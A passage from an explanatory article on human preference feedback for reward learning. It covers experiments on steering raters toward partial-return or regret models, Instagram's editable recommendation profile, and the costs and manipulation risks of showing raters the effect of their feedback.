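| Showing each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, then choosing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

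The first intervention isn't practical, because a developer who already knew the correct score for every path wouldn't need labels. The last is the easiest to implement. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Most of the interventions also helped the system learn the rules of the game, but one made it worse. People trained to compare partial returns made choices that fit the algorithm's assumptions more closely, but the system learned less from those choices than from untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which several different sets of rules could explain the same choices.

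The researchers also had trouble predicting the effects of their own wording. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move people toward a third formula, based on where each path left the car. The question moved people significantly toward regret, but not toward the intended formula.

These results don't apply directly to most chatbot training, where a rater judges a single answer and the formulas make no practical difference. The results could matter for agents that take many steps, because a rater might be approving of either the progress so far or the decisions that led to it.

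### Does conforming change what people report?

Adapting people to an algorithm is different from learning what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they want to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This can be harmless, because a rater who knows that the system will compare scores so far can still truthfully say which is higher.

The experiments can't show whether real preferences would survive the training, because participants were applying rules the researchers had taught them, not their own values. The researchers could also check the results against the correct rules, which nobody has for a chatbot. If an annotator finds an answer condescending but has been trained to consider only whether it solves the user's problem, her label will fit the formula better but leave out her objection. The developer might see more consistent labels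 and not know that such objections were missing.

### Editing interests on Instagram

Some platforms now show users in words what a recommender has inferred about them and let them edit it. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, which shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. The feature launched in December 2025 for Reels, Instagram's short videos, and expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed that June.

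Some recommended posts also carry a label naming the interest that led to them, such as "From Running." A user who sees too many running videos can click on the label and change that interest. The label helps explain why a post appeared, which the Facebook users in earlier interviews didn't know. But the summary describes interests built up over time, so a user still can't see what a particular like added.

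People can't use the control to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026). *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company was testing further features but had not addressed some of users' biggest requests. *User Control*, a page from Instagram's parent company, Meta, also lists Dear Algo, a feature for requesting topics, and custom feeds on Meta's Threads app.

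Instagram says that recommendations adapt to these edits, but its announcement gives no figures on how much or for how long. Social Media Today wrote that the control gives people "at least the illusion" of influence. Researchers could test the effect of the edits with matching accounts, as they did for TikTok's "Not Interested" button. They would also need to check whether the AI-written list of topics is complete, because it could sound right and still leave out much of what affects the ranking.

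An editable profile works best when the edits affect only the person who makes them. In a chatbot trained on everyone's feedback, one user might remove an inference that another wants to keep, and the developer would still have to decide how to combine their edits.

### Time, false confidence and easier steering

Showing raters what their feedback does takes time they could spend giving more feedback. In the film experiment, reviewing three statements after each of 20 choices added 60 small decisions. The researchers compared models after the same number of choices, not the same amount of participants' time. The advantage of editing shrank as participants made more choices, so a few extra choices might have improved the model as much as the edits did.

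The work can also tire people. In the driving game, participants who learned to calculate regret in one setting and then moved to another reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned the simpler formula. The researchers suspect this is why the training did not carry over to the second setting. Influence scores rely more on computing than on the annotator's effort, but they are available only after a reward model has been trained, and by then the annotator may have moved on to another project.

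False confidence, like that of the internet radio listeners who had the short tutorial, may be harder for a developer to notice. A clear sentence such as "You love emotional depth" could encourage it by not showing how little evidence supports the statement. The tool could show how uncertain each statement is, or withhold a statement until several choices support it. But waiting would lose some of the benefit, since edits help most when there are few choices.

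The same tools make strategic feedback easier. An editable list would let the rater in the citation-and-flattery example encourage citations while discouraging flattery. This helps when the model serves only her, but in pooled training it also gives more control to people with a reason to misreport. Amershi and colleagues similarly warn that explaining a search engine's ranking would help web page owners manipulate it.

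A developer can limit the risk by giving the edits less weight, or by letting raters remove an inference but not add one. The second option lets a rater correct a mistake about her choice, but not claim a preference that the choice gave no sign of. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, it improved accuracy more than letting people choose any level, but it didn't help on films.
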